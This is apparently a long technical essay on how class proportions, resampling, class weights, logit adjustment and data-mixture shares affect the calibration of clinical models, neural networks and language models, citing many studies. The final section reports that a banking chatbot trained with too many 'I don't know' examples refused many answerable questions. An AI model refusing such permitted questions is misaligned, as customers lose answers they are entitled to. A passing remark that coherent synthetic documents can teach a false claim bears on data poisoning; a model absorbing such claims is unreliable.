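Liu concludes that one recalibration step eliminates the damage from resampling. Recalibration clearly improved the SMOTE models, but Liu did not recalibrate the untreated models, so the comparison cannot show that SMOTE followed by Platt scaling is better than Platt scaling alone. Much of the error existed before any resampling. SMOTE raised the average error only from 0.082 to 0.089 for the boosted models and from 0.023 to 0.033 for the random forests. Recalibration therefore probably removed much ordinary overconfidence along with the effect of SMOTE. In a smaller check on two of the datasets, reported in Liu's appendix, random forests with SMOTE and Platt scaling did no better than untreated ones. Both had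 an error of 0.032, and the untreated forests did slightly better with three other ways of grouping the predictions.

SMOTE's gain in ranking also disappeared after Platt scaling. AUROC had risen from 0.850 to 0.867 with SMOTE, then fell to 0.848. Liu held back 30% of the training data to fit the Platt curve, which accounted for about 29% of the loss in a control experiment. Liu attributes the rest to SMOTE and the calibration step. A single Platt curve cannot change the order of patients, but Liu pooled predictions from five rounds of cross-validation, and using a different curve in each round could have changed it.

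The results for individual datasets match the earlier advice about events. The study's design left about 24% of each dataset's minority cases for fitting the curve. On the two datasets where this gave roughly 65 to 70 events, Platt scaling had the lower error (0.039 against 0.050, and 0.026 against 0.043). On Adult, an income dataset that had about 460 events for fitting, isotonic regression had the lower error (0.011 against 0.023). The most imbalanced dataset had only about eight events for fitting. Both methods had tiny errors there, but so would a model that gave everyone the base rate of 1.4%.

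Liu applied prior correction to the boosted SMOTE models, and their average error did not change significantly, going from 0.090 to 0.096. On the Adult dataset, it rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Liu's explanation is that SMOTE changes the distribution of features within the minority class, which the correction formula assumes stays the same. Another likely cause is that the log-odds of boosted trees shift less than the formula predicts. In the retrained clinical models described earlier, SMOTE moved one boosted model's log-odds by about 0.4, whereas the formula predicts 3.0. Subtracting the full 3.0 would leave that model's odds about 14 times too low. If this is the main reason, prior correction could also fail for boosted trees trained on plain duplicates, which leave the within-class distribution unchanged. Liu did not test that, or any correction of the undersampled models.

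The paper also gives inconsistent sizes for Adult. It describes a sample of 8,000 records, 1,915 of them in the minority class, which would leave about 3,060 training records after undersampling. Elsewhere it says about 18,700 training records remained. The larger figure may belong to the full dataset from which Liu drew the sample. Liu uses that figure to argue that undersampling harms calibration even when plenty of data remain, and the argument is weaker if the model had only about 3,060 records.

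### Leaving the data alone

Someone who only needs decisions can skip both rebalancing and correction. Suppose the clinic's doctors want to flag patients whose risk is at least 10%. They could train on balanced data, apply prior correction and use a threshold of 10%. They could leave the balanced model uncorrected and use a threshold of 91.7%, the probability it gives for a true risk of 10%. Or they could train on the original data and use a threshold of 10%. If the odds formula holds, all three methods flag the same patients, apart from chance differences between the trained models. Training on the original data takes the fewest steps, discards no records and does not depend on the formula.

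A change in the base rate doesn't necessarily require retraining either. The likelihood ratios stay the same, so only the threshold has to change, as Alsulaimawi stresses. In the original clinic, reaching a 10% risk takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 11, so a positive blood test, with a ratio of 10, falls just short. In the second clinic, where the base rate is 5%, a ratio of 2.1 is enough, so the doctors should flag everyone who tests positive.

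Doctors can derive a threshold from the harms of a false alarm and a missed case. This requires calibrated probabilities but no data. A developer can instead tune the threshold on labelled patients, as in the benchmark where tuned thresholds outperformed SMOTE. Tuning works even if the probabilities are wrong, but it requires data from patients who had the outcome, and the threshold suits only the base rate and harms at the time of tuning. Calibrated probabilities are still needed to tell a patient their risk, or to choose a different threshold for a doctor who would accept more false alarms.

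In the ovarian tumour study by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, lowering the threshold had much the same effect as balancing, and Piccininni and colleagues conclude that random resampling is "hard to justify" when the aim is calibrated predictions. Rebalancing followed by correction is still reasonable in some cases. Phelps and colleagues consider datasets with millions of records, where fitting a complex model to all of them takes too long and discarding most of the common class loses little precision. In a case-control study, the proportions are already altered. A developer may also inherit a balanced model without the original records, or have to use a support vector machine or a single decision tree, whose ranking can improve with rebalancing. With very large datasets and case-control studies, the developer usually knows the proportions and can start with prior correction, then check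 the result on whatever patients with known outcomes are available. For a single tree or a support vector machine, the prior correction formula poorly describes what the model has learned, so recalibration on held-out patients is safer.

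## Why neural networks may not learn the proportions they are given

The odds formula gives the probability that minimizes the loss when sick and healthy patients share the same features. No model can label all of these patients correctly, so the best probability depends on the class proportions. This situation is rare for a large neural network, because few training examples are exactly alike and the network can label every one of them correctly. Decision trees grown until their leaves are pure also label every training example correctly, so class weights have little effect on them. In a network, the effect of class weights depends on how long training lasts.

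### Cats, dogs and a thousand passes

Byrd and Lipton (2018) made the first direct study, in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained an image classifier to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each from a standard collection called CIFAR-10. They tried 17 class weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. For each weighting, they trained networks from nine random starting points for 1,000 passes (*epochs*) through the data and recorded the share of test images that the networks labelled "dog".

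The weights had a large effect in the early epochs, but it faded. By the end of training, most weightings gave results indistinguishable from no weighting. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of the random starts for a single weighting. The first figure is slightly inflated because each weighting's label was a majority vote over nine networks, but the comparison suggests that the choice of weighting affected the labels no more than the random start did.

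Cats and dogs are easy to tell apart, so a perfect classifier's predictions would not depend on the weights. Byrd and Lipton therefore flipped 5% of the training labels in each class. By the odds formula, a weight of 256 should then turn a photograph's 5% chance of carrying the wrong label into 93%. The weights still made no meaningful difference to the share of images labelled "dog", because the network could memorise the wrong labels along with the right ones.

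Removing images did have a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the networks labelled more test images as the other class, and class weights chosen to compensate did not restore the balance. Undersampling, duplication and class weights have the same target in theory, but in a network that fits all its data, only undersampling seems to keep its effect. Byrd and Lipton counted the labels the networks assigned and did not examine the predicted probabilities, so their results provide little direct evidence about calibration.

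### Why the effect fades

Data are *separable* if a model can put all the sick patients on one side of a boundary and all the healthy ones on the other. Suppose that on some marker x, all 9,900 healthy patients in the clinic's training file measure 4 and all 100 sick ones measure 6. A logistic regression gives log-odds of a(x − c), where c is the cut-off at which the prediction is 50% and a is the steepness of the curve. A steeper curve always brings the predictions closer to the right answers, so the loss has no minimum and training keeps raising a. Once a is large, the best cut-off is

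c = 5 + ln(99/w) / (2a),

where w is the class weight on sick patients.

| Steepness a | Cut-off without weights | Cut-off with w = 99 | Risk at x = 5.1 without weights | Risk at x = 5.1 with w = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.23 | 5 | 21% | 73% |
| 30 | 5.08 | 5 | 67% | 95% |
| 100 | 5.02 | 5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The weight adds the same 2.3 to the log-odds in every row, but the log-odds keep growing, so both cut-offs approach 5, the midpoint of the gap between the classes. This limit is the *maximum-margin* boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. It depends on where those examples are, not how many there are. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, point out that class weights act like copies of the records, and that copies do not move this boundary. The effect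 of duplicating records should therefore fade just as the effect of class weights does.

The effect of class weights fades slowly. For linear models on separable data, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove an upper bound on the distance between the learned boundary and the maximum-margin boundary. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of training steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. They also show that if a model can separate only part of the data, class weights continue to determine the solution on the rest.

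### What keeps class weights effective

Stopping training early preserves some of the effect, because the curve is not yet steep. A penalty on large parameters, known as L2 regularisation or weight decay, also preserves some of it by limiting how steep the curve becomes. Byrd and Lipton found that this penalty restored part of the effect, and so did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Dropout did not restore it. Dropout switches off random units during training but does not limit the size of the parameters.

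The size of the shift is still unpredictable. With the same class weight, the table shows a gap between 21% and 73% for a patient at 5.1 when the penalty holds the steepness at 10, and a gap between 67% and 95% when the penalty allows a steepness of 30. Byrd and Lipton ask how anyone should choose a penalty to get the right weighting.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of cross-entropy, which falls exponentially as a correct prediction becomes more confident. Multiplying an exponential by 99 only shifts it sideways by a fixed amount. They propose losses that fall like 1/z, where z measures how far a prediction is on the correct side. In the marker example, such a loss puts the cut-off at 5.82 without weights and at 5 with a weight of 99, however steep the curve is. But the weights no longer have their usual meaning. In the setting they analyse, the weight that works is about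 the cube of the class ratio, which is nearly a million for a ratio of 99. Their loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy, which doesn't measure how well calibrated the probabilities are.

### Logit adjustment

*Logit adjustment* changes a network's outputs instead of the importance of each example. A classification network produces a raw score, or logit, for each class, then exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) use logit adjustment in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* for *long-tailed* data, in which a few classes are common and many are rare. They want a classifier that does equally well on every class, so they apply prior correction towards equal proportions.

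Suppose that 90% of the training photographs show dogs, 9% foxes and 1% wolves. For a new photograph, the adjustment subtracts the natural logarithm of each class's share from its score:

| | Dog | Fox | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training share | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Logarithm of share | −0.1 | −2.4 | −4.6 |
| Network's score | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Probability | 70.8% | 17.5% | 11.7% |
| Adjusted score | 4.1 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
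| Adjusted probability | 5.5% | 13.4% | 81.1% |

The photograph looks far more like a wolf than a dog, and "dog" had the highest probability only because wolves were rare. If the animals appear in new photographs in the same proportions as in the training data, the unadjusted 11.7% is still the right probability of a wolf. The adjusted figure is right only where the three animals are equally common.

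A developer can instead build the adjustment into training by *adding* the logarithms to the scores before computing the loss. To reach the sums 4.0, 2.6 and 2.2, the network must produce scores of 4.1, 5.0 and 6.8, which the developer then uses unchanged. Menon and colleagues warn against combining the two versions. Also subtracting the logarithms from these scores would raise the wolf's probability to 98%.

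Both versions reduced the *balanced error*, the error rate averaged over classes. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, it fell from 27.2% to 22.6% with the subtraction and to 22.3% with the training version. Multiplying the logarithms by the best constant before subtracting them reduced the error to 19.1%. The best constant would be 1 if the network's probabilities were right. Menon and colleagues explain that other values compensate for poor calibration, and *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) makes calibration on the training distribution a necessary condition for an unbiased adjustment. The marker example shows why, since moving the log-odds by 4.6 greatly changes a prediction of 10% but barely changes one of 99.9999%.

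Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021) prove in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* that, for linear models on separable data, constants added to the scores during training lose their influence in the limit, just as class weights do. Multiplying the scores by a different factor for each class has a lasting effect, because the effect grows with the scores. These factors can harm the rare class early in training, however, so Kini and colleagues combine them with added constants. The gains that Menon and colleagues report suggest that ordinary training, with its penalties and limited number of epochs, stops well short of the limit.

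### The learned prior and the class counts

Dividing by class shares assumes that the network has learned those shares. In *Prior2Posterior*, Bhat, More and colleagues (2024) test this assumption by averaging a network's predicted probabilities over its training data. If the average for wolves is 0.5% when 1% of the images are wolves, the network's learned prior for wolves is half their actual share. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, they found the learned prior was higher than the actual share for common classes and lower for the others.

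In *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026) measured the same gap on several datasets. The table shows how far the average prediction for a class was above or below that class's share of the training data.

| Dataset | Largest class ÷ smallest | Common classes | Middle classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | +6% | −5% | −29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | +5% | −12% | −59% |
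| CIFAR-100 | 100 | +4% | −18% | −72% |
| ImageNet | 256 | +0.5% | −2% | −13% |

In the third row, the rare classes get only about 28% of the probability that their counts imply, so a correction based on counts would leave their probabilities too low by a factor of about 3.5. The ImageNet data are more imbalanced but show a much smaller gap between the learned and implied probabilities, so the class ratio alone does not determine the size of the gap.

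These gaps probably come from the penalty on large parameters, incomplete training, and the random cropping and flipping of training images, since plain cross-entropy alone should rule them out. If a network has a free constant for each class and training reaches a minimum, the average prediction on the training data must equal the class share. Otherwise, changing the constant would lower the loss. Zhu and colleagues note that a network giving 100% to the correct class of every training image would also reproduce the counts exactly. The gaps may well be wider on new images. In a network trained on the ImageNet data, accuracy on rare classes was nearly half as high on test images as on training images.

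Corrections based on counts can therefore be too weak, and sometimes they are too strong. *Posterior Re-calibration for Imbalanced Datasets* (Tian, Glaser and colleagues, 2020) cites work on labelling the pixels of street scenes, where the full correction produced too many false detections of small classes. Tian and colleagues raise the ratio of class shares to a power λ, which they tune on held-out data. With λ at 0.5, the 90-fold correction between dogs and wolves shrinks to about 9.5-fold. Zhu and colleagues tune a similar exponent when applying the correction during training, and find that 1 is not the best value on most datasets. On a dataset of place photographs, 1.3 worked best, though they appear to have chosen it by its results on the test images.

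Bhat and colleagues divide by the learned prior instead. On CIFAR-100 with a class ratio of 200, dividing by class counts raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 43.4% to 48.7%, and dividing by the learned prior raised it to 49.6%. Most of the gain was therefore available from class counts alone. The choice of prior mattered more for networks already trained with an adjusted loss. On ImageNet, correcting such networks by class counts made them worse because it corrected them twice, while the learned prior improved one of them from 53.8% to 54.7%. *Neural Prior Estimation* (2026) also avoids class counts and learns a substitute from the network's internal features.

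Better accuracy does not show that the probabilities are right. Bhat and colleagues call a correction optimal if it brings the average prediction for each class to its target, but many wrong adjustments also do this. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) measures calibration and reports much larger errors on long-tailed CIFAR-100, where most confident predictions are for common classes. An overall calibration error would therefore mostly describe the common classes and could hide large errors in the rare ones.

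A developer who has trained a network on balanced patient records can easily check the prior it learned before dividing its odds by 99. The check is to average the network's predictions over held-out patients, half of them sick. If the average is far from 50%, dividing by 99 will give the wrong odds.

### What this implies for large language models

No network can fit its pretraining text exactly if it sees most documents about once and the same words are followed by different text in different documents. Such data are not separable. Xu and colleagues' result for the part of the data that a linear model cannot separate suggests that proportions should still influence what a network learns from such text, although this is an inference from much simpler models.

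Finetuning sets are smaller, and developers often repeat them. Suppose one contains 100 different questions, each with a single answer, 70 of them "yes" and 30 "no". A large model can memorise all 100, after which giving the "no" examples triple weight should matter less and less. If the set instead contains the same question 100 times, answered "yes" 70 times and "no" 30 times, the model cannot memorise one answer that fits every example. The best prediction for "no" is 30%, or 56% with triple weight, however long training lasts. New and varied documents differ from both cases because they add new inputs. By analogy with the images that Byrd and Lipton removed, the effect of adding such documents should not fade as the effect of copies does.

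The closest direct test is another experiment by Byrd and Lipton, who finetuned BERT, a small early language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Class weights lost their effect here too, but with the more extreme weights, the share of pairs labelled as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle. Developers usually finetune BERT for three or four epochs, and the weights would still have had a clear effect at that point. A finetuning set therefore has to be repeated far more often than usual before its proportions stop mattering. There seems to be no comparable experiment on a large model that generates text.

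## How the data mixture enters a language model's predictions

The classes a language model predicts are tokens, but developers rarely change the proportions of tokens directly. They change the shares of sources such as code, encyclopedias and fiction, and most common words occur in all of them. The effect of changing the shares on a prediction therefore depends on which source the preceding text seems to come from.

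### An average over sources

Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, write the training distribution as a weighted sum of the distributions of its sources. If source i has share kᵢ and produces a given text with probability Pᵢ(text), the mixture produces that text with probability

P(text) = k₁P₁(text) + k₂P₂(text) + …

A model that minimises cross-entropy on this mixture should predict the next token as follows:

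P(next token | text) = sum over sources of P(source i | text) × Pᵢ(next token | text).

Each source's prediction counts in proportion to how probable that source is, given the text so far. Bayes' rule supplies these weights. For two sources A and B,

odds of A given the text = (share of A ÷ share of B) × (P_A(text) ÷ P_B(text)).

This is the clinic's formula, with sources replacing sick and healthy patients and the text replacing the blood test. If a developer multiplies A's share relative to B's by 20, the odds of A over B also increase 20 times in every context, provided the mix of content in A's documents stays the same.

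Suppose the training data contain one story about a friendly dragon for every four about a dangerous one, and the developer upsamples the friendly stories 20 times. If a story opens with a dragon landing near a village, the dragon could be either friendly or dangerous. Smoke and screaming would make it more likely that the dragon is dangerous.

| Evidence in the text so far | Probability of a friendly story before | After |
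|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 for friendly | 71% | 98% |
| Neutral | 20% | 83% |
| 5 to 1 for dangerous | 4.8% | 50% |
| 50 to 1 for dangerous | 0.5% | 9% |

Upsampling can change a probability by at most about 63 percentage points, which happens when the original probability is near 18%, so the neutral opening is almost the worst case. The multiplier stays at 20 as evidence accumulates, so if each sentence favours the true kind of story by 5 to 1, two sentences are enough to outweigh it. Upsampling should therefore matter most for openings, short prompts and other texts whose source is unclear, and hardly at all where a tag names the source.

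A large multiplier can be harmless, as it is in multilingual models. Many developers raise each language's share of the training data to the power 1/T, then rescale the shares to sum to one. XLM-R and mT5, two models that Chen and colleagues list, used a T of 3.33. A language with a thousandth as much text as English then gets about an eighth of English's share, which multiplies its odds relative to English by about 126. But a few words usually reveal which language a text is in, so a model is unlikely to switch to the rarer language halfway through an English sentence.

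Rebalancing changes the odds of individual words less than the odds of sources. If the dragon's next action is to smile in 40% of friendly stories and 2% of dangerous ones, the probability of a smile after the neutral opening rises from 9.6% to 33.7%. The odds of a smile rise about fivefold, less than the twentyfold rise in the odds that the story is friendly, because both kinds of story contain smiles.

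A developer can easily break the condition that A's documents stay the same. If the developer writes new friendly stories instead of repeating the old ones, and the new ones all begin "Once upon a time", that opening becomes stronger evidence of a friendly dragon. The multiplier then varies from text to text, as it did from patient to patient with SMOTE.

### Whether models compute this average

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) tries to explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. It proposes that language models average over the hidden concepts that could be behind a text, weighting each by its probability given the text. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) similarly treats pretraining data as a mixture of tasks and the prompt as evidence that reweights them.

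Nobody can calculate the exact average for web text. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, therefore trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial sequences from sources they had designed. One model was trained on tosses of coins that landed heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with every bias equally likely. On new coins of the first kind, the first model's better prior made its loss over 256 tosses 2.293 bits lower than the second model's, close to the exact calculation of 2.290. They also trained models on an equal mixture of three families of sequence. After four tokens, the loss of four-layer models was only 0.0025 and 0.0052 bits higher than that of the exact average in two runs. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports a similar result for a mixture of three kinds of regression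 problem, where a transformer needed only a few examples to identify the right kind.

Context did not make up for a source missing from the training mixture. When Feder and Urbanke shuffled the token labels so that the sequences no longer fitted the training family, the model's loss after 1,024 tokens was still 2.31 bits per token higher than that of a predictor given the true source. The exact average had nearly the same excess loss, 2.30 bits per token.

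Large models trained on ordinary text follow Bayes' rule less closely. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that such models often start with biased expectations about a coin, then update roughly as the rule requires. *BayesBench* (2026) showed models up to 100 flips and found that their predictions moved in the right direction, but smaller models stayed too close to 50% and larger ones often became overconfident. If a model gives too much weight to the evidence in its context, upsampling will lose its effect sooner than the formula predicts. For example, a model that squared every likelihood ratio would treat evidence of 50 to 1 for a dangerous dragon as 2,500 to 1. After upsampling, it would give the friendly story a probability of 0.2% instead of 9%.

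### What people write, what happens and what a model reports

The source formula describes how often people write something, which can differ from how often it happens and from what a model reports as true. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates the difference with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues text should match how often writers mention heads, which may be more than 60% of the time out of habit. A model that guesses the next toss should always predict heads, because that guess is right most often. Only a model that states the probability should answer 60%. The difference between guessing an outcome and stating its probability may explain some of the overconfidence in *BayesBench*, which prompted models to predict the next flip.

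The gap between what people write about and what happens is called *reporting bias*, and researchers have studied it since at least 2013. People leave out what everyone knows. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) cites the example that "people murder" is a more likely phrase than "people breathe". Books mention green bananas more often than yellow ones, and RoBERTa, a small language model, gave green as the colour of most bananas.

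Larger models partly overcame this bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of 521 objects. Choosing the colour that books most often mention with each object was right 36% of the time, and the earlier small models did about as well. The largest versions of PaLM and GPT-3 reached 65% and 63% with five examples in the prompt, and over 80% on objects with a single typical colour. They may still have relied on frequencies, because the relevant frequency is how often each colour follows a phrase such as "most bananas are", and people who write that phrase usually state the ordinary colour. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned how writers use "most".

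The bias is harder to overcome where the text gives fewer clues. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) found that models almost always gave a higher probability to a teacher buying a laptop than to a laptop buying a teacher, but did so less consistently for a nanny tutoring a boy over a boy tutoring a nanny. Kamath and colleagues found that people who caption images rarely mention positions, counts, absences or what happened before. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a huge web collection, describe a spatial relation visible in the image. Larger models and more captions did not fix the resulting weaknesses, but captions from annotators told to include such details helped. Increasing the share of ordinary captions would not have the same effect, because it only repeats what people already chose to mention.

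*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tests base rates more directly, by comparing models' answers with ten datasets on the US population. A uniform guess scored 0, and a distribution that matched the data as closely as sampling error allows scored 100. In the simpler tasks, the best models averaged 22 when the researchers read off the probability of each answer to a question such as whether a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana. They averaged 41 when the researchers asked for the probability itself, which fits Wagner and Abend's advice to have models state probabilities explicitly. On a set of harder tasks, someone who knew only each outcome's overall average, and not how it varied between groups, would have scored 46. Measured against that baseline, the models would all score close to zero. The newest models tested were GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, so current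 ones may do much better.

A model's answers can also be far more uniform than the text it learned from. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected answers from 105 models in 96 categories. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 63% of the total. It would have made up 12% if the models had answered in proportion to word frequency. For vegetables, 92% of the answers were "carrot". Only 4 of the 828 answers were "potato", although it is the more common word.

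Better calibration to text does not necessarily make a model more truthful. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can match token frequencies perfectly and still assign high probability to a false statement that people often write. It also cites a proof by Kalai and Vempala that a calibrated model must invent facts at a rate related to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. Upsampling a source that contains a false claim should therefore make the model repeat the claim more often in neutral contexts. The model may or may not also assert the claim when someone asks for the truth, because the request itself affects which text is likely to follow.

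### Contradictory answers at equal frequency

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether a right and a wrong answer that occur equally often get equal probability, as they would if frequency alone determined a model's predictions. The training data contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data the errors were random, and in the other they followed a consistent false rule, such as expanding a(b+c) to ab + c.

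Comparing the right answer with a single wrong one is misleading. If a model gives half its probability to the right answer and divides the rest evenly among ten possible errors, the right answer is more probable than each error, by 50% to 5%, even though the errors together are just as probable. Krestnikov therefore compared the right answer with all the errors that the program that generated the problems could have produced. On this measure, a model that only reproduced frequencies would score 50%.

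When the errors in the training data were random, models with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer a probability of 59.0%. Smaller models gave it less than 50%, at least partly because they also gave probability to errors that never occurred in training. On a second set of problems, models with only 12 million parameters favored the correct answer. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the models showed no preference for the truth. They gave the correct answer between 43.5% and 48.8%, and between 46.7% and 49.3% when both answers were equally long.

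Coherent falsehoods probably escape because a model can learn to predict them. A false rule gives one definite answer to each problem, so the model can learn it alongside the true rule and assign each a probability that matches its share of the data, as it would with two sources. Random errors have no such pattern to learn. But this does not fully explain the 59%, since an ideal predictor would still assign the errors a total probability of 50%.

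Krestnikov originally proposed that models favour whichever system of answers they can store more compactly, but withdrew the claim after two experiments designed to show this failed. In one, the correct answer's share did not rise as the number of constants needed to store the false rule increased from 1 to 64. The predictability of the errors did seem to matter in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct answer's share was 54–57% against random errors, about 50% against a consistent rule, and only 43–45% when a single digit in the problem determined which error appeared. In that last case, the correct answer still had more probability than the specific error in the data, and its lower share may just reflect weaker arithmetic. One consistent rule, which changed only the first multiplication, was an exception and left the correct answer with 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter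 models, for unknown reasons.

These results suggest a small correction to the idea that a model's probabilities simply match the frequencies in its training data. When 20% of the training solutions were correct and the rest contained random errors, the correct answer got 36%. When the false solutions were coherent, the models favoured the more frequent answer. The smallest models favoured the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions were false, and in 90% of pairs when 80% were. Models trained on Wikipedia paragraphs showed no preference for the originals over copies in which names had been changed consistently, such as "France" to "Japan". Synthetic documents that all presuppose one claim, including those about AI conduct, are coherent by design, so the tendency to favour correct answers over random errors offers little protection if the claim is false.

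### Exposure and loss weight

A developer can also give a source more influence by multiplying its loss, without showing the model any more of it. As with class weights, this is equivalent in the formula to giving the source a larger share of the data. *Beyond Data Schedule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of loss weighting from that of data share in experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Every run in the table used 26.25 billion tokens of general knowledge and 3.75 billion of mathematics, a ratio of 7 to 1. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

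| Training | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first, then mathematics | 29.5% | 36.6% |
| Mathematics first, then knowledge | 31.8% | 0.8% |
| Mixed throughout, equal weights | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Mixed throughout, double weight on mathematics | 32.3% | 38.6% |

The overall shares do not determine what the model can do at the end of training. The model lost almost all its mathematical ability when the mathematics data came first, even though it had seen as much mathematics as in the other runs. The formula assumes that the model has fitted the whole mixture, which is not true of a model that has just trained on billions of tokens from one source.

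Doubling the weight on mathematics raised the GSM8K score by 11 points without harming knowledge, though the gain on MMLU, which tests knowledge, is too small to mean much. Li and colleagues explain that changing the mixture instead can give a different result because, at a fixed batch size, a larger share for mathematics leaves room for fewer examples of knowledge, which makes the estimate of how to improve on knowledge noisier. Weighting does not change the number of examples. The experiment did not measure the probability the model assigned to mathematical text in a neutral context, so it does not test the formula's prediction about source odds.

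Loss weights also make published mixtures less informative. Li and colleagues developed a method that automatically weights each source in inverse proportion to the square root of its current loss. In the 7-to-1 setting, it ended up weighting mathematics 2.41 times as heavily as knowledge. By the formula, the final target ratio of knowledge to mathematics was about 2.9 to 1, so someone who knew only the data shares would calculate the wrong base rate.

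### Facts that appear only above a threshold

The source formula makes the odds rise smoothly with a source's share, but it assumes that the model has learned what the source contains. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can learn almost none of a source's facts until the source's share passes a threshold. They trained models on web text mixed with biographies of invented people, then asked them to complete facts such as a person's birthplace or employer. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies, recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the data or less, and improved steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, recalled almost nothing at 30% and about 80% of the facts at 40%.

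Longer training barely helped below the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the data, the smaller model was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of the facts. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. Such a model minimizes its loss by storing whatever reduces it most per unit of capacity, so it stores common patterns in web text before the birthplace of a rarely mentioned person. Raising the biographies' share increases how much storing each fact reduces the loss. Once this exceeds the reduction from the web patterns, the model stores many facts at once. Larger models have capacity left for rarer facts, so their threshold is lower.

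A small model below the threshold might still continue a biography with a plausible but wrong city. Upsampling biographies could then make them more likely in neutral contexts well before it made their facts more accurate. The result also casts doubt on choosing mixtures by training tiny models, as Olmo 3's developers did, because a source that doesn't seem to help a tiny model may still help a large one.

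The threshold depends on how often each fact occurs as well as on the source's total share. Gu and colleagues got models to memorise more biographies by discarding some at random, which left more repetitions for the rest. Adding shorter versions that stated the same facts also worked. A single claim takes up hardly any capacity compared with 320,000 biographies, so a developer who repeats one claim across thousands of documents can probably teach it with a far smaller share of the data than the thresholds in these experiments.

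## Label, refusal and confidence rates after finetuning

Developers often finetune a language model on examples with a few fixed answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for product reviews, or "I don't know" for questions it should decline. The proportions of these answers correspond most closely to the proportions of sick and healthy patients in the clinic's records. If negative reviews go from 20% to 50% of the data, the formula predicts that the odds of "negative" against all other answers will rise fourfold for every review. But people also use finetuned models on tasks outside the finetuning data, where the new answer rates may or may not carry over.

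### More negative reviews

In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on two versions of a dataset of reviews from the online shop Flipkart. About 20% of the reviews were negative in the original version and 50% in the rebalanced one. The researchers then tested both finetuned models on other tasks. The table shows the share of correct answers.

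| Test | No finetuning | About 20% negative | 50% negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 51.5% | 77.2% | 57.8% |
| Amazon reviews | 31.8% | 38.7% | 38.8% |
| Toxic text | 38.5% | 39.1% | 50.1% |

Krishna and colleagues suggest that balancing helps on tasks that need an unbiased signal, such as detecting toxic text, while the natural proportions help on tasks with similar proportions, such as IMDB. The explanation for IMDB does not fit, because half of its reviews are negative, which is closer to the balanced data. Their other results suggest a simpler reason, which is that balancing worsened an existing error. Both models labelled too many IMDB reviews negative, and the balanced model did so more often. Negative Flipkart reviews are longer than positive ones, so the models may have learned to treat length as a sign of a negative review, which it isn't on IMDB. By the formula,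 an IMDB review with a 30% probability of "negative" in the model trained on natural proportions would get 63% in the balanced model.

The gain on toxic text may not be real. Krishna and colleagues report two scores on this test for the model trained on 20% negative reviews, 39.1% here and 49.1% in their main results, although its other scores are the same in both places. If 49.1% is correct, balancing added only one point, which could be chance with 2,000 test examples. Even a real gain to 50% would not show that the model got better at recognizing toxicity, since models finetuned on paraphrases, logical entailment and arithmetic scored between 47% and 51%. The large drop on IMDB is the only clear effect of balancing here.

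### Teaching a banking model to refuse

A bank's chatbot should decline a question if the documents it retrieves don't contain the answer. In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot to do this with examples that pair a customer's question with documents on the right topic but without the answer, and the reply "I don't know". They varied the share of these examples from 10% to 30% in steps of two percentage points. The best trade-off was at 22%, and above 26% the model refused many questions that it could have answered. The final model refused 12.0% of 258 test questions, compared with 4.3% for the model they started from and 20.2% for GPT-4.1.

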